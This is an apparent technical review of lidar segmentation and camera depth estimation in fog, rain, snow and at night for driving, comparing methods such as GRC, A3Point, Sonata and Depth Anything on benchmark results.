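The image is $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, and the sensor covers angles from $\phi_{\text{up}}$ above the horizon to $\phi_{\text{down}}$ below it. Suppose the image has 2,048 columns and 64 rows, and the sensor covers 3 degrees up and 25 degrees down. A point on the road 20 m ahead and 1.7 m below the sensor lies 4.9 degrees below the horizon, so it falls in column 1,024, row 18.

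In a range image, a snowflake 2 m from the sensor falls in the same pixel as a point on the road about 20 m away along the same line. Many programs keep only the nearest point in each pixel, so the snowflake would replace the road point. Even if the snowflake were in the next pixel, the same filter would process both points together. In a grid of 10 cm cells, the two points are about 180 cells apart, and the snowflake has mostly empty space around it.

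Missing echoes leave fewer points on each object, whether the point cloud is arranged in cells or as a range image. A cell-based network skips the empty cells, but a network that uses range images filters the blank pixels together with the real values. Both kinds of network usually also take reflection strength as an input. Fog weakens echoes, so a white car in fog can return as little light as a dark car in clear air.

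Range images also have a weakness in clear weather. Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, retrained several networks under the same conditions. FRNet, a range-image network, had the highest mIoU on clear SemanticKITTI scans, at 66.0. When they merged pedestrians and cyclists into one class, FRNet scored only 55.6 on that class, while MinkNet scored 83.5.

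### SemanticSTF and SemanticKITTI-C

SemanticSTF, from 2023, has a class label for every point in real scans from dense fog, light fog, rain and snow. The scans come from STF, an older dataset for detecting objects in bad weather. SemanticKITTI-C applies eight simulated corruptions, each at three severities, to SemanticKITTI's validation scans: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk (interference between lidars), incomplete echoes and a change of sensor. Researchers usually train a network on SemanticKITTI's clear scans, then test it on SemanticSTF and SemanticKITTI-C without further training.

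Real bad-weather scans are much harder to label than simulated ones. In *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026), by Li, Li and colleagues, a MinkNet scored 62.7 mIoU on clear SemanticKITTI scans, 53.0 on the simulated SemanticKITTI-C and 31.4 on the real SemanticSTF. Range-image networks did far worse on the real scans. In tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, CENet fell from 60.9 on clear scans to 47.7 on SemanticKITTI-C and 7.8 on SemanticSTF.

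Weather is probably not the only cause of that collapse, because SemanticSTF was also recorded with a different car on different roads. Abou Haidar and colleagues tested networks on ParisLuco3D, a Paris dataset with some rain. After training on nuScenes, which uses the same lidar model, CENet scored 31.6 and MinkNet 32.5. After training on SemanticKITTI, which uses a different lidar, MinkNet scored 33.3 but CENet only 2.9. A range image depends on the sensor's angles and number of beams, so a network that uses range images, such as CENet, can fail on a new sensor in any weather.

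Results on simulated corruptions do not show that one arrangement is always better, either. The next table gives some of Abou Haidar and colleagues' scores on SemanticKITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which applies the same corruptions to nuScenes.

| Network | Test set | Clean | Fog | Snow | Motion blur | Crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkNet, cubic cells | SemanticKITTI-C | 64.3 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 58.3 |
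| Cylinder3D, cylindrical cells | SemanticKITTI-C | 63.2 | 37.1 | 46.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 |
| CENet, range image | SemanticKITTI-C | 62.6 | 42.7 | 53.6 | 52.7 | 45.4 |
| MinkNet, cubic cells | nuScenes-C | 73.5 | 53.6 | 40.4 | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| Cylinder3D, cylindrical cells | nuScenes-C | 76.1 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 42.1 | 44.4 |
| CENet, range image | nuScenes-C | 73.3 | 67.0 | 61.6 | 58.3 | 60.9 |

On SemanticKITTI-C, MinkNet handles fog and crosstalk better than CENet but fails under motion blur. On nuScenes-C, the pattern reverses. Abou Haidar and colleagues suggest that networks trained on SemanticKITTI's denser scans learn to rely on fine geometric detail, which some corruptions destroy. This could explain why MinkNet fails under motion blur, but not why Cylinder3D handles motion blur better on the dense scans than on the sparse ones. Developers should therefore test their chosen network on data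 from the intended sensor.

The main reason to use range images is speed. SemanticKITTI's lidar records 10 scans per second, and no network in the SemanticKITTI-C comparison could process them that fast on a Jetson AGX Orin. SalsaNext, another range-image network, came closest at 9.2 scans per second, while MinkNet processed 4.7.

### Moving and dropping points in training

Physically simulating fog or snow requires a separate model for each condition. Most recent work instead imitates two effects that different kinds of bad weather share, displaced and missing points. During training, these methods shift each point by a small random amount, called jittering, and delete some points.

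PointDR, published with the SemanticSTF dataset, uses both changes. In Li and colleagues' reproduction, it raised MinkNet's score on SemanticSTF from 31.4 to 33.9. LiDARWeather (2024) jitters selected points and uses reinforcement learning to choose which points to drop, and reached 39.5. *Source-Only Cross-Weather LiDAR via Geometry-Aware Point Drop* (2025) adds a module that uses the scan's geometry when dropping whole regions of points.

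These methods were developed on cell-based networks and do not always work on range-image networks. PointDR lowered the scores of three of the four range-image networks that Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested. LiDARWeather raised CENet's score from 7.8 to 18.3, but lowered its score on clear scans by 2.8 points.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues designed two additions for range images. One is a small classifier that learns to distinguish the features of clean scans from random noise, then reduces the weight of pixels that look more like the noise. The other corrects reflection strength by replacing the mean and spread of its features with values typical of clear weather, much as in style transfer. CENet's score rose to 25.6, and that of RangeViT, a transformer for range images, rose from 10.2 to 28.9, with almost no loss on clear scans.

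### Separating geometry from reflection strength

A small cell-based network can score higher than either of these by ignoring reflection strength. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared SemanticKITTI with SemanticSTF in *Towards Explicit Geometry-Reflectance Collaboration for Generalized LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* and found that the distribution of reflection strengths differed much more between the two datasets than the distribution of distances. They then retrained a small MinkNet on coordinates alone. Its score on SemanticSTF rose from 24.4 to 37.3, while its score on clear scans fell only from 63.8 to 62.6.

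Changes in reflection strength may come from the sensor rather than the weather, because two lidars can report the same surface on different scales. The results by condition give this explanation some support. Removing reflection strength raised the score by 11.7 points in light fog but only 2.8 in dense fog, where the weather should have altered it most. However, dense fog also removes many points from the cloud, which could have limited the gain.

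Reflection strength still contains useful information, such as the outline of a traffic sign or the edge of a road. The group's method, GRC, therefore processes it separately:

1. A MinkNet without reflection strength computes geometric features from the 3D cells.
2. A 2D network computes reflection features from a range image. It normalizes each scan by its own statistics, which removes an overall change in brightness.
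3. For each location, both branches output an average feature $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which acts as a measure of uncertainty.
4. The program combines the two averages and gives more weight to the branch with the smaller $\sigma$:

$$f = \alpha\,\mu_{\text{geo}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_{\text{ref}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{e^{1/\sigma_{\text{geo}}}}{e^{1/\sigma_{\text{geo}}} + e^{1/\sigma_{\text{ref}}}}$$

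5. A further module summarizes the whole reflection image in a few vectors and passes them to the geometric features, because large outlines survive noise better than single pixels do.

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 for geometry and 1 for reflection, the geometric feature gets 73% of the weight. An additional loss discourages the branches from encoding the same information.

Simply adding the branches' features gave a score of 36.5, slightly less than geometry alone, while the full method reached 42.5. That is 18.1 points above the small MinkNet's score, but 12.9 of those points come from deleting an input. With a larger MinkNet, GRC raised the score by 12.3 points, from 31.4 to 43.7.

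GRC's lead of 3.0 points over the previous best method, LiDARWeather, if anything understates its advantage. LiDARWeather scored 39.5 using the larger MinkNet, and GRC leads by 4.2 points when it uses that network too. A fairer test would also retrain LiDARWeather without reflection strength, but Yang, Hu and colleagues do not include this test in their main comparisons.

### A3Point and over-strong augmentation

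Heavy snow can remove far more points than mild augmentation does, but strengthening the augmentation to match can make the labels wrong. If a program deletes 80% of a car's points and scatters the rest, the remainder may look like a bush. Training the network to call it a car then teaches it to mistake bushes for cars. Li and colleagues call this semantic shift.

Augmentation raised MinkNet's score on SemanticSTF but lowered it on clear scans. Without augmentation, MinkNet scored 62.7 on clear scans and 31.4 on SemanticSTF. Moderate augmentation gave 59.7 and 38.0, and heavy augmentation gave 55.5 and 37.1, both lower than with moderate augmentation.

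Their method, A3Point, deletes between 20% and 80% of the points and jitters the rest by varying amounts. It then decides region by region whether to trust the label. Prediction errors alone cannot settle this, because networks also confuse similar classes, such as road and sidewalk, when the label is correct. A3Point therefore learns what ordinary confusion looks like:

1. The network labels the original, unaltered scan.
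2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, learns 32 typical patterns of predictions for each class. One pattern for sidewalk might be "mostly sidewalk, partly road".
3. The network labels the augmented scan, and the autoencoder compresses those predictions in the same way.
4. If a prediction lies within the normal spread of the closest pattern for its labeled class, the program trains on the label as usual.
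5. Otherwise the program drops the label and pulls the prediction toward the closest pattern of any class.

In the example, an ordinary car pattern would not include "mostly vegetation", so the program would no longer label the scattered points as a car.

The wide range of augmentation alone raised the score on SemanticSTF from 31.4 to 38.7. Dropping unreliable labels raised it to 40.2, and adding the replacement patterns raised it to 41.3. A3Point also kept the score on clear scans at 62.5, compared with 60.4 for the same augmentation without A3Point.

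The program may drop labels that the network could have learned from, because it cannot distinguish a ruined car from an intact one that the network badly misclassifies. In both cases, the prediction is unusual for a car. Scores rose from 28.1 to 57.5 for motorcycles and from 67.1 to 88.3 for cars, but fell from 38.5 to 29.0 for trucks and from 14.6 to 7.6 for other vehicles. The score for people was 45.3, ten points below LiDARWeather's. The experiments do not show whether dropped labels caused these lower scores.

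### How much accuracy is still missing

The table gives mIoU on SemanticSTF for networks trained on clear-weather SemanticKITTI scans, except in the last row, where the network was trained on SemanticSTF's own labels.

| Method | Dense fog | Light fog | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RangeViT | 16.5 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| RangeViT with the two additions for range images | 29.5 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 | 28.9 |
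| Small MinkNet | 29.5 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Small MinkNet, no reflection strength | 32.3 | 37.7 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 37.3 |
| Small MinkNet with GRC | 38.1 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 42.5 |
| Larger MinkNet | 30.7 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 | 31.4 |
| Larger MinkNet with LiDARWeather | 36.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 33.1 | 39.5 |
| Larger MinkNet with A3Point | 41.1 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 41.3 |
| Trained on SemanticSTF | 51.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 54.7 |

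Li and colleagues present A3Point as the new best method, but their comparison omits GRC, which has a higher overall score. A3Point scores about 3 points higher than GRC in dense fog and snow, while GRC scores higher in light fog. A method's overall score can be higher than its score in any of the four conditions, presumably because the overall score pools the points from all the scans before computing IoU, as ACDC's server does with pixels.

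In every condition, the best method trained on clear scans scores below the network trained on SemanticSTF. The gap ranges from 10.8 points in dense fog to 19.7 in rain. The overall score understates the gap because the network trained on SemanticSTF scored zero for motorcycles and motorcyclists, probably from having too few examples. Without those two classes, its mean is 61.2 and GRC's is 43.0, so the gap grows from 12 to 18 points.

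Rare classes also distort comparisons between methods. GRC raised the score for motorcyclists from 0 to 60, which alone adds 3.2 points to the mean. Scores for cars are already high, at 88.3 with A3Point and 89.4 with SemanticSTF's labels, while bicycles score only 4.1 and 42.1, respectively.

Gains on simulated corruption don't reliably predict gains in real weather. Yang, Hu and colleagues report that LiDARWeather improved SPVCNN, a network that combines cells and points, by 10.3 points on SemanticSTF, which contains real weather, but by only 0.4 on SemanticKITTI-C, which simulates corruption.

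### Partial labels and mixed scans

Labels from the target conditions would close much of the gap, but 3D labels are slow to make. Annotators can save time by drawing scribbles, a few lines per object, instead of labeling every point. The loss is then computed only on the labeled points, and a teacher network can supply pseudo-labels for the rest.

A few labels in each of many scenes can be more useful than complete labels for a few scenes. *Sonata* (Wu, DeTone and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ScanNet, a dataset of 3D scans of rooms with 1,201 training scenes. An ordinary point-cloud transformer scored 25.8 mIoU when trained on 12 fully labeled rooms, 1% of the scenes. It scored 60.1 when trained on all the rooms with only 20 labeled points in each, about 24,000 in total. The 12 rooms contain far more labeled points, but they show fewer kinds of furniture. An annotator would still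 have to open all 1,201 scenes, so labeling time would fall proportionally less than the number of labeled points.

LaserMix, a semi-supervised method from 2023, also uses unlabeled data, by mixing labeled and unlabeled scans. It relies on the fixed angle of each beam in a spinning lidar. Low beams mostly hit the road, and high beams hit buildings and trees. LaserMix cuts a labeled and an unlabeled scan into bands by beam angle and swaps every other band between them. Each band keeps its original height, so the road stays at the bottom. The student network then trains on the mixed scans, with human labels in some bands and pseudo-labels in the others.

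Mixing scans does little by itself to improve labeling in bad weather. PolarMix, which exchanges sectors between two scans and pastes in rotated copies of objects, raised the small MinkNet's score on SemanticSTF only from 24.4 to 26.0. A mix of two clear scans still lacks the false points and weakened echoes that bad weather produces.

### Transferring image features to points

Cars with both cameras and lidar can supply a training signal without any labels. Wozniak, Ericsson and colleagues (2026), in *HilDA*, project each lidar point into the matching camera image and look up DINOv2's feature at that pixel. The lidar network learns to produce the same feature from the points alone. For a point $i$ that falls on pixel $j$, the loss is

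$$1 - \cos\big(h(f_i),\, q_j\big)$$

where $f_i$ is the lidar network's feature, $q_j$ is DINOv2's, and $h$ is a small network that matches their lengths. A point on a bus thus gets a feature like the one DINOv2 computes for the picture of the bus. After this pretraining, a developer fine-tunes the lidar network on whatever labels exist. It needs no camera in use.

Earlier methods copied only DINOv2's final layer. *HilDA* copies the last two layers and a summary of the whole scene, and also trains the network to predict which areas will be occupied in the next scan. Images contain little information about exact distance or motion, so this second task adds detail that DINOv2 lacks.

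### Sonata and the shortcut through coordinates

Pretraining on point clouds alone worked poorly for years. Wu and colleagues froze the backbone of an earlier method, trained one linear layer on its features, and got only 21.8 mIoU on ScanNet. DINOv2's image features, projected onto the same points, gave 63.1.

Self-supervised training on point clouds may fall short because of a problem called the geometric shortcut. The training asks a network to give the same point similar features in two altered views of a scene. A network can do this by encoding the point's height above the floor or the direction its surface faces, without learning to distinguish a chair from a table. This information is hard to hide. Blanking out an image patch removes all its information, because that information is in the pixel values. Hiding a point's color still leaves its coordinates available, because the network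 uses them to determine which points are neighbors.

*Sonata* uses self-distillation, like DINOv2, with small crops and partly masked scenes for the student and larger, unmasked views for the teacher. Several changes make the shortcut harder to use:

- The group removed the decoder, the part of the network that restores full resolution, and applied the loss to coarser groups of points. This raised the linear-layer score from 20.7 to 60.4.
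- A program jitters the masked points more strongly than the others.
- Masking starts with patches of 10 cm that cover 30% of the scene and soon grows to patches of 40 cm that cover 70%. The early, easier task encourages the network to use color and surface direction before it comes to depend on coordinates.

The linear-layer score reached 72.5 with a larger network and 140,000 scenes. These scenes appear to include ScanNet's validation rooms, without their labels, so the test rooms may not have been entirely new to the network.

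### Concerto and training on few scenes

Combining Sonata's features with DINOv2's improved results further, so the two must contain different information. *Concerto* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a network by self-distillation, as in *Sonata*, while also training it to predict DINOv2's feature for each image patch from the points that fall inside it. A linear layer on the resulting features scored 77.3 on ScanNet, compared with 75.9 for joining the separate features of Sonata and DINOv2, which also requires images at inference.

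The next table shows ScanNet results with few labels. "Linear" means that only a linear layer was trained on the frozen backbone.

| Training | 1% of scenes | 5% | 10% | All scenes | 20 points per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 25.8 | 48.9 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 60.1 |
| Sonata, linear | 43.6 | 62.5 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| Sonata, full fine-tuning | 45.3 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 70.5 |
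| Concerto, linear | 48.2 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Concerto, full fine-tuning | 46.5 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 80.7 | 73.3 |

With 12 labeled rooms, Concerto's linear layer beat full fine-tuning by 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that with so little training data, the whole test set is effectively out-of-distribution. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can distort good features. But the difference is small, and the choice of the 12 rooms could easily matter as much. The linear layer's advantage almost vanishes with 5% of the scenes and reverses with 10%, and Sonata shows no such advantage at any of these sizes.

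### From rooms to roads

In lidar scans of streets, unlike scans of rooms, the points thin out with the square of the distance. Lemke, Liniger and colleagues (2026), in *Vernata*, found that Sonata's features change with this density, so the same ground gets different features near the sensor and far from it. They trained the student on thinned-out scans while the teacher received the full ones, and they added image features from DINOv2. With a linear layer, mIoU on Waymo, a large driving dataset, rose from 49.8 to 57.1. Most of the gain came from the image features, since thinning alone gave 50.9.

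*Towards Foundation Models for 3D Scene Understanding* (Yang, Abdelsamad et al., 2026) addresses a different weakness. Features that are the same for every car do not help to separate two parked cars. The paper's method, PointINS, therefore also trains the network to predict an arrow from each point to the center of its object. Without labels, the network could predict useless arrows, so the method adjusts their lengths to a realistic distribution and makes neighboring points with similar features agree on a center. Taking this distribution from an automatic grouping of the points worked almost as well as taking it from labeled objects.

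They measured panoptic quality (PQ), which scores both the class and the separation of objects:

$$\text{PQ} = \frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \text{IoU}}{TP + \frac{1}{2}FP + \frac{1}{2}FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of predicted objects that match a real one, $FP$ is the number that don't, and $FN$ is the number of real objects the network missed. If a network finds one of two cars with an IoU of 0.8 and misses the other, PQ is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53.

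| Training on nuScenes | 0.1% of labels | 1% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 24.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Sonata | 27.1 | 34.7 | 70.0 |
| DOS, on which PointINS builds | 33.6 | 41.2 | 70.5 |
| PointINS | 34.9 | 42.5 | 72.3 |

PointINS adds 10.6 points with 0.1% of the labels, although DOS, an earlier self-supervised method, had already achieved most of that gain. Training with 1% of the labels still gives a much lower score than training with all of them. Sonata, which added almost 20 points of mIoU with 1% of ScanNet's scenes, adds only 0.5 points of PQ here. The scores are not directly comparable, and this version of Sonata had less pretraining data. Still, success with few labels indoors evidently does not guarantee success on clear roads, let alone in snow.

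### Few labels and bad weather together

The main experiments for Sonata, Concerto, Vernata and PointINS include no tests in bad weather. The most direct evidence comes from methods that transfer image features to points. On nuScenes-C, Wozniak and colleagues list a mean score of 54.2 mIoU for a network without pretraining and 64.8 for one pretrained with LiMoE, an earlier method of this type. This 10.6-point gain is far larger than the 1.3 points that Sonata's pretraining added on clean nuScenes scans, though the networks differ. It suggests that pretraining can improve robustness as well as general accuracy. However, both networks tested on nuScenes-C were fine-tuned on all the labels, and the corruption was simulated.

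Wozniak and colleagues also transfer *HilDA*'s backbone to SemanticSTF, but they adapt it with labels from that dataset. Their experiment therefore tests how well the features work in bad weather when bad-weather labels are available, not whether a few clear-weather labels are enough. The 2024 lidar method that uses 1, 5 or 10 labeled bad-weather scans addresses both bad weather and scarce labels, but its task is narrower, mainly separating the points caused by weather from the rest.

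Combining the two lines of work could both help and hurt. Training on thinned-out scans should help in fog, which also removes points, although fog removes distant points first and Vernata's program removes them evenly. Sonata's defense against the geometric shortcut could hurt, because it makes the network rely more on its other inputs, which indoors are color and surface direction. For a lidar without a camera, the main other input is reflection strength, which was the least reliable input in GRC's experiments on SemanticSTF.

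Researchers could settle much of this without new annotation by fine-tuning pretrained backbones on 1% of SemanticKITTI's clear-weather scans, with and without reflection strength as an input, and testing them on SemanticSTF.

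## Estimating depth and 3D structure from cameras in poor conditions

A camera records the color and direction of incoming light but, unlike a lidar, doesn't measure distance. Distance can't be determined from one photograph alone, because a nearby toy car and a distant real car can look the same. Networks can still estimate depth from a single image (monocular depth estimation) by learning regularities such as the usual size of cars and the way a road narrows toward the horizon. Fog and darkness hide these cues, and darkness and rain also disrupt one of the two common ways of training such a network.

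### Learning from lidar or from video

Training with measured depth is straightforward. A car records images and lidar scans together, and the loss compares predicted and measured distance wherever a lidar point falls on a pixel. However, Yan, Zhang and Tan (2025), in *ER-LoRA*, note that outdoor lidar points often cover only a fraction of the scene, and that in rain some come from reflections.

The other way needs only video:

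1. A depth network predicts the distance of every pixel in one frame.
2. A second network estimates how the camera moved between that frame and a neighboring one.
3. From the distances and the motion, a program computes where each point should appear in the neighboring frame. It copies the colors it finds there to rebuild the first frame.
4. The loss measures how much the rebuilt frame $\hat I$ differs from the real frame $I$:

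$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\big(1 - \text{SSIM}(I, \hat I)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,|I - \hat I|$$

SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical patches. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a point 10 m ahead appears 100 pixels to the right of the image center, and the car drives forward 1 m. The point should now appear 111 pixels to the right. If the network predicted 20 m, the program would sample the image 105 pixels to the right and probably find a different color, so the loss would push the prediction toward 10 m. Video from one camera is not enough to determine the overall scale, because doubling every distance and the car's motion would produce the same images.

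This method assumes that a point has the same brightness in both frames. At night, headlights move with the car, so a patch of road gets brighter as the car approaches. If its brightness rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the correct depth gives a difference of 0.10, but a wrong depth that matches it to another patch with brightness 0.20 gives no difference, so training favors the wrong depth. Photon noise adds more differences between the frames. In rain, reflections on the road move as if they lay below its surface, and drops on the lens stay in the same part of the image however the car moves.

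### Error measures

If $d_i$ is the predicted distance at pixel $i$ and $d_i^*$ the true one, the two most common error measures are the absolute relative error and the root mean square error:

$$\text{AbsRel} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|d_i - d_i^*|}{d_i^*}, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (d_i - d_i^*)^2}$$

A third measure, $\delta_1$, is the share of pixels for which the larger of the predicted and true distances is less than 1.25 times the smaller. Suppose a network predicts 24 m for a point at 20 m and 13 m for a point at 10 m. The relative errors are 20% and 30%, so AbsRel is 25%. RMSE is 3.5 m, and $\delta_1$ is 50%, because the ratio is 1.2 for the first point and 1.3 for the second.

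Before scoring, many papers rescale each predicted depth map, and often shift it, to fit the true depth. The scores then measure whether the scene has the right shape, not whether the distances in meters are right. A car in use has no true depth available for this correction, so its errors could be much larger than the reported ones.

Monodepth2, a widely used network that learns depth from video, is less accurate in rain and much less accurate at night. *RoSAMDepth* (Gao, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports Monodepth2's absolute relative error (AbsRel) on nuScenes as 13.3% on clear days, 15.7% in rain and 24.2% at night. On the Oxford RobotCar dataset, the error rises from 12.1% by day to 39.1% at night.

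Adding night video to the training data doesn't solve the problem. *DepthDark* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MonoViT, trained directly on day and night video from nuScenes, had an error of 173% on the night images, while MonoFormer, trained only on KITTI video, had an error of 31%. The networks differ, so the training data may not account for the whole gap, but an error of 173% is hard to explain without a faulty training signal.

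### Using clear-image depth as the target

A depth network that works by day can supply training targets for night images, because darkness does not change the distances in a scene. In md4all (2023), an image generator turns daytime photographs into night or rain versions, and a student network learns to predict from each altered image the depth that a teacher network predicted from the original. This loss never compares two night frames, so changes in brightness between frames do not disrupt training. However, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's errors, and its only night training images are those the generator produces.

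Using a network the same size as Monodepth2, md4all reduced the night error from 24.2% to 19.2% on nuScenes and from 39.1% to 12.2% on RobotCar. Its daytime error on RobotCar was 11.3%, so most of the original loss of accuracy at night on that dataset must have come from unfamiliar appearance. Zeng and colleagues note that RobotCar's camera processing produces cleaner night images, which may explain why a larger gap between day and night error remains on nuScenes.

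Later methods also train on real night images, using a teacher model's predicted depth as the target. To decide which predictions to trust, many of them rebuild the image from a neighboring frame and check that the error at each pixel is small. Gao and colleagues showed that this test can miss large depth errors. When they multiplied a car's predicted depth by factors from 0.25 to 4, the rebuilding error rose at only a few scattered pixels, because neighboring pixels on a car look alike. They therefore average the error over each object that the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines, and give the whole object less weight if the average is high. Together with two other uses of the outlines, this lowered the depth error at night from 17.9% to 17.4% on nuScenes and from 11.0% to 10.7% on RobotCar.

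Altered images help much less when the backbone is strong. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned all of DINOv2 on daytime video, with and without md4all's altered images. Adding the images left the night error on nuScenes at 18.7% and lowered the rain error from 13.7% to 12.8%. On two datasets not used in training, the error rose slightly, from 12.3% to 12.7% on RobotCar at night and from 10.6% to 11.1% on DrivingStereo in rain.

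### Depth Anything and its adaptations

Depth Anything (2024) uses a teacher model and a student model on a much larger scale. The teacher learned from 1.5 million images with known depth and then predicted depth for 62 million unlabeled photographs. The student trained on those photographs and the predicted depths. Version 2 replaced the labeled photographs with about 500,000 computer-generated images, which have an exact depth at every pixel.

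DepthAnything-AC (2025) adapts Depth Anything V2 to bad conditions by training it to predict consistent depth for a clear image and a darkened, foggy, snowy or blurred copy. In tests by Zhang, Li and Yang (2026), in *OpenDepth*, this reduced the error at night only slightly, from 20.0% to 19.8% on nuScenes and from 23.9% to 22.7% on RobotCar, and did not change it in real rain or fog.

Yan and colleagues' method, ER-LoRA, uses no bad-weather images at all. It fine-tunes DINOv2 on 15,000 daytime images from nuScenes with low-rank updates, and chooses the size of each update from the weight matrix it changes. If the matrix has singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure the strengths of its components, the size is proportional to

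$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^\gamma}{\sum_j \sigma_j^\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed exponent. Four equally strong components give a value of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the value is 1.2. Matrices dominated by a few components therefore get small updates. A penalty also discourages changes to the strongest components, which probably contain much of what makes the pretrained features robust.

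The supervised version of ER-LoRA learns from lidar and from depth predicted by Depth Anything V2. It had a lower error than Depth Anything V2 in rain, fog and snow, and on nuScenes at night. In snow, however, its AbsRel was only slightly lower, and its $\delta_1$ accuracy was worse, at 66% compared with 73%. Its training images came from nuScenes, which gave it an advantage on that dataset. Full fine-tuning on the same data did almost as well on nuScenes at night (14.9% error, compared with 14.8% for ER-LoRA), so most of the gain there came from DINOv2 and the training data.

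DepthDark simulates night images by darkening computer-generated daytime scenes, adding up to several light sources with their flare, and then adding the camera's photon noise and three kinds of electronic noise. Zeng and colleagues used about 74,000 pairs of day and night images to fine-tune Depth Anything V2, with added layers that also take a grayscale copy of the image as input. On nuScenes at night, the simulated images alone reduced the absolute relative error (AbsRel) only from 27.2% to 26.4%, while the full method reduced it to 21.0%. Ordinary LoRA trained on the same images had a higher AbsRel (23.3%) than the full method, but a better $\delta_1$ (69% versus 63%) and a lower RMSE (5.2 m versus 7.8 m). On RobotCar, the added layers did better than LoRA on every measure.

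OpenDepth, from October 2026, starts from Step1X-Edit, an image-editing model. Such models learn to change an image's style but keep its layout, so their features should depend less on lighting and weather. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 79,000 images, most of them computer-generated. Each image has a dark, noisy copy, sometimes with added fog, snow or blur. The network is trained to predict the same true depth for both versions, keep their features similar in four early blocks, and reconstruct a compressed version of the clear image from the altered one.

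How much each part helps depends on the condition. On nuScenes at night, training on altered copies lowered the error from 18.0% to 16.6%, matching the features lowered it to 14.8%, and reconstruction lowered it to 14.5%. In rain, the first two steps lowered the error only from 11.9% to 11.5%, and reconstruction then reduced it to 9.7%.

The table gives AbsRel in percent. Each group uses different testing rules, so scores are comparable only within a group.

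| Tested by | Method | nuScenes, night | RobotCar, night | DrivingStereo, rain | DrivingStereo, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Depth Anything V2, small | 20.0 | 23.9 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DepthAnything-AC, small | 19.8 | 22.7 | 12.5 | 10.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenDepth | 14.5 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| Yan and colleagues | Depth Anything V2 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
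| Yan and colleagues | ER-LoRA, supervised | 14.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Depth Anything V2 | 27.2 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | DepthDark | 21.0 | 15.7 | – | – |

Depth Anything V2's error on RobotCar ranges from 8.6% to 23.9% depending on the testing rules, so those rules matter more than the choice of method. OpenDepth has the largest gains in real rain and fog, but Zhang and colleagues compared it with small versions of Depth Anything, while OpenDepth's editor, Step1X-Edit, is a far larger network. The figure of 79,000 images also excludes the editor's earlier training data. On KITTI images with artificial corruptions, OpenDepth's advantage was much smaller, and in simulated snow its error was slightly higher than Depth Anything V2's (11.7% versus 11.5%).

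### Event cameras

None of these methods can recover detail that the camera never recorded. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore add an event camera as a second sensor in *Adapting Depth Anything to Adverse Imaging Conditions with Events*. An event camera records brightness changes instead of frames. Each pixel independently reports the time and direction of a change whenever its brightness rises or falls by a set amount. The camera can record edges in very bright and very dark areas without the blur of a long exposure, but it records almost nothing when the camera and scene are still and the light is constant.

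ADAE keeps Depth Anything frozen and trains an adapter that combines its features with features from an event camera. During training, ADAE measures how much the values vary within each patch of the image and of the event data, using their entropies $E_f$ and $E_e$. It then pulls the combined features toward the event features with weight $E_e/(E_e+E_f)$. If a headlight has turned a patch almost uniformly white, $E_f$ might be 0.1 and $E_e$ 0.4, so the events get 80% of the weight. To handle motion blur, ADAE also uses the events to locate the edges of objects during the exposure.

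On driving images with artificial over- and underexposure, ADAE reduced the error in badly exposed areas from 34% to 23% and left it about the same elsewhere. On real blurred images, it reduced the error from 97% to 79% on one dataset and from 82% to 68% on another, but raised it from 36% to 40% on a third. Depth edges, which the blur correction should sharpen, got slightly worse on the two datasets where the overall error fell. In all these tests, the "true" depth was Depth Anything's own prediction for a clean image, so the scores measure how well ADAE restores that prediction.

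ADAE's average error within 30 m was 2.75 to 2.89 m on three real night drives from the MVSEC dataset, compared with 2.78 to 2.95 m for the best earlier method that combines events and frames. Peng and colleagues do not report how Depth Anything performs on these drives without events, so these results do not show whether the event camera is worth adding.

### Reconstructing a scene from many views

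Several photographs of a scene contain much more information about depth than one does. The classical method, structure from motion, finds distinctive points, matches them between images, and computes the camera positions and 3D points that best fit the matches. A final step called bundle adjustment refines the camera positions and 3D points together. If smoke or blur hides the distinctive points, the matching fails, and so do the steps that depend on it.

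Feed-forward reconstruction replaces this sequence with one pass through a network. VGGT (2025) splits each image into patches with DINOv2 and adds a vector for the camera. Its layers alternate between comparing patches within each image and comparing them across all images. It outputs each camera's position, direction and field of view, along with depth maps and 3D points. Pi3, MapAnything and Depth Anything 3 work similarly.

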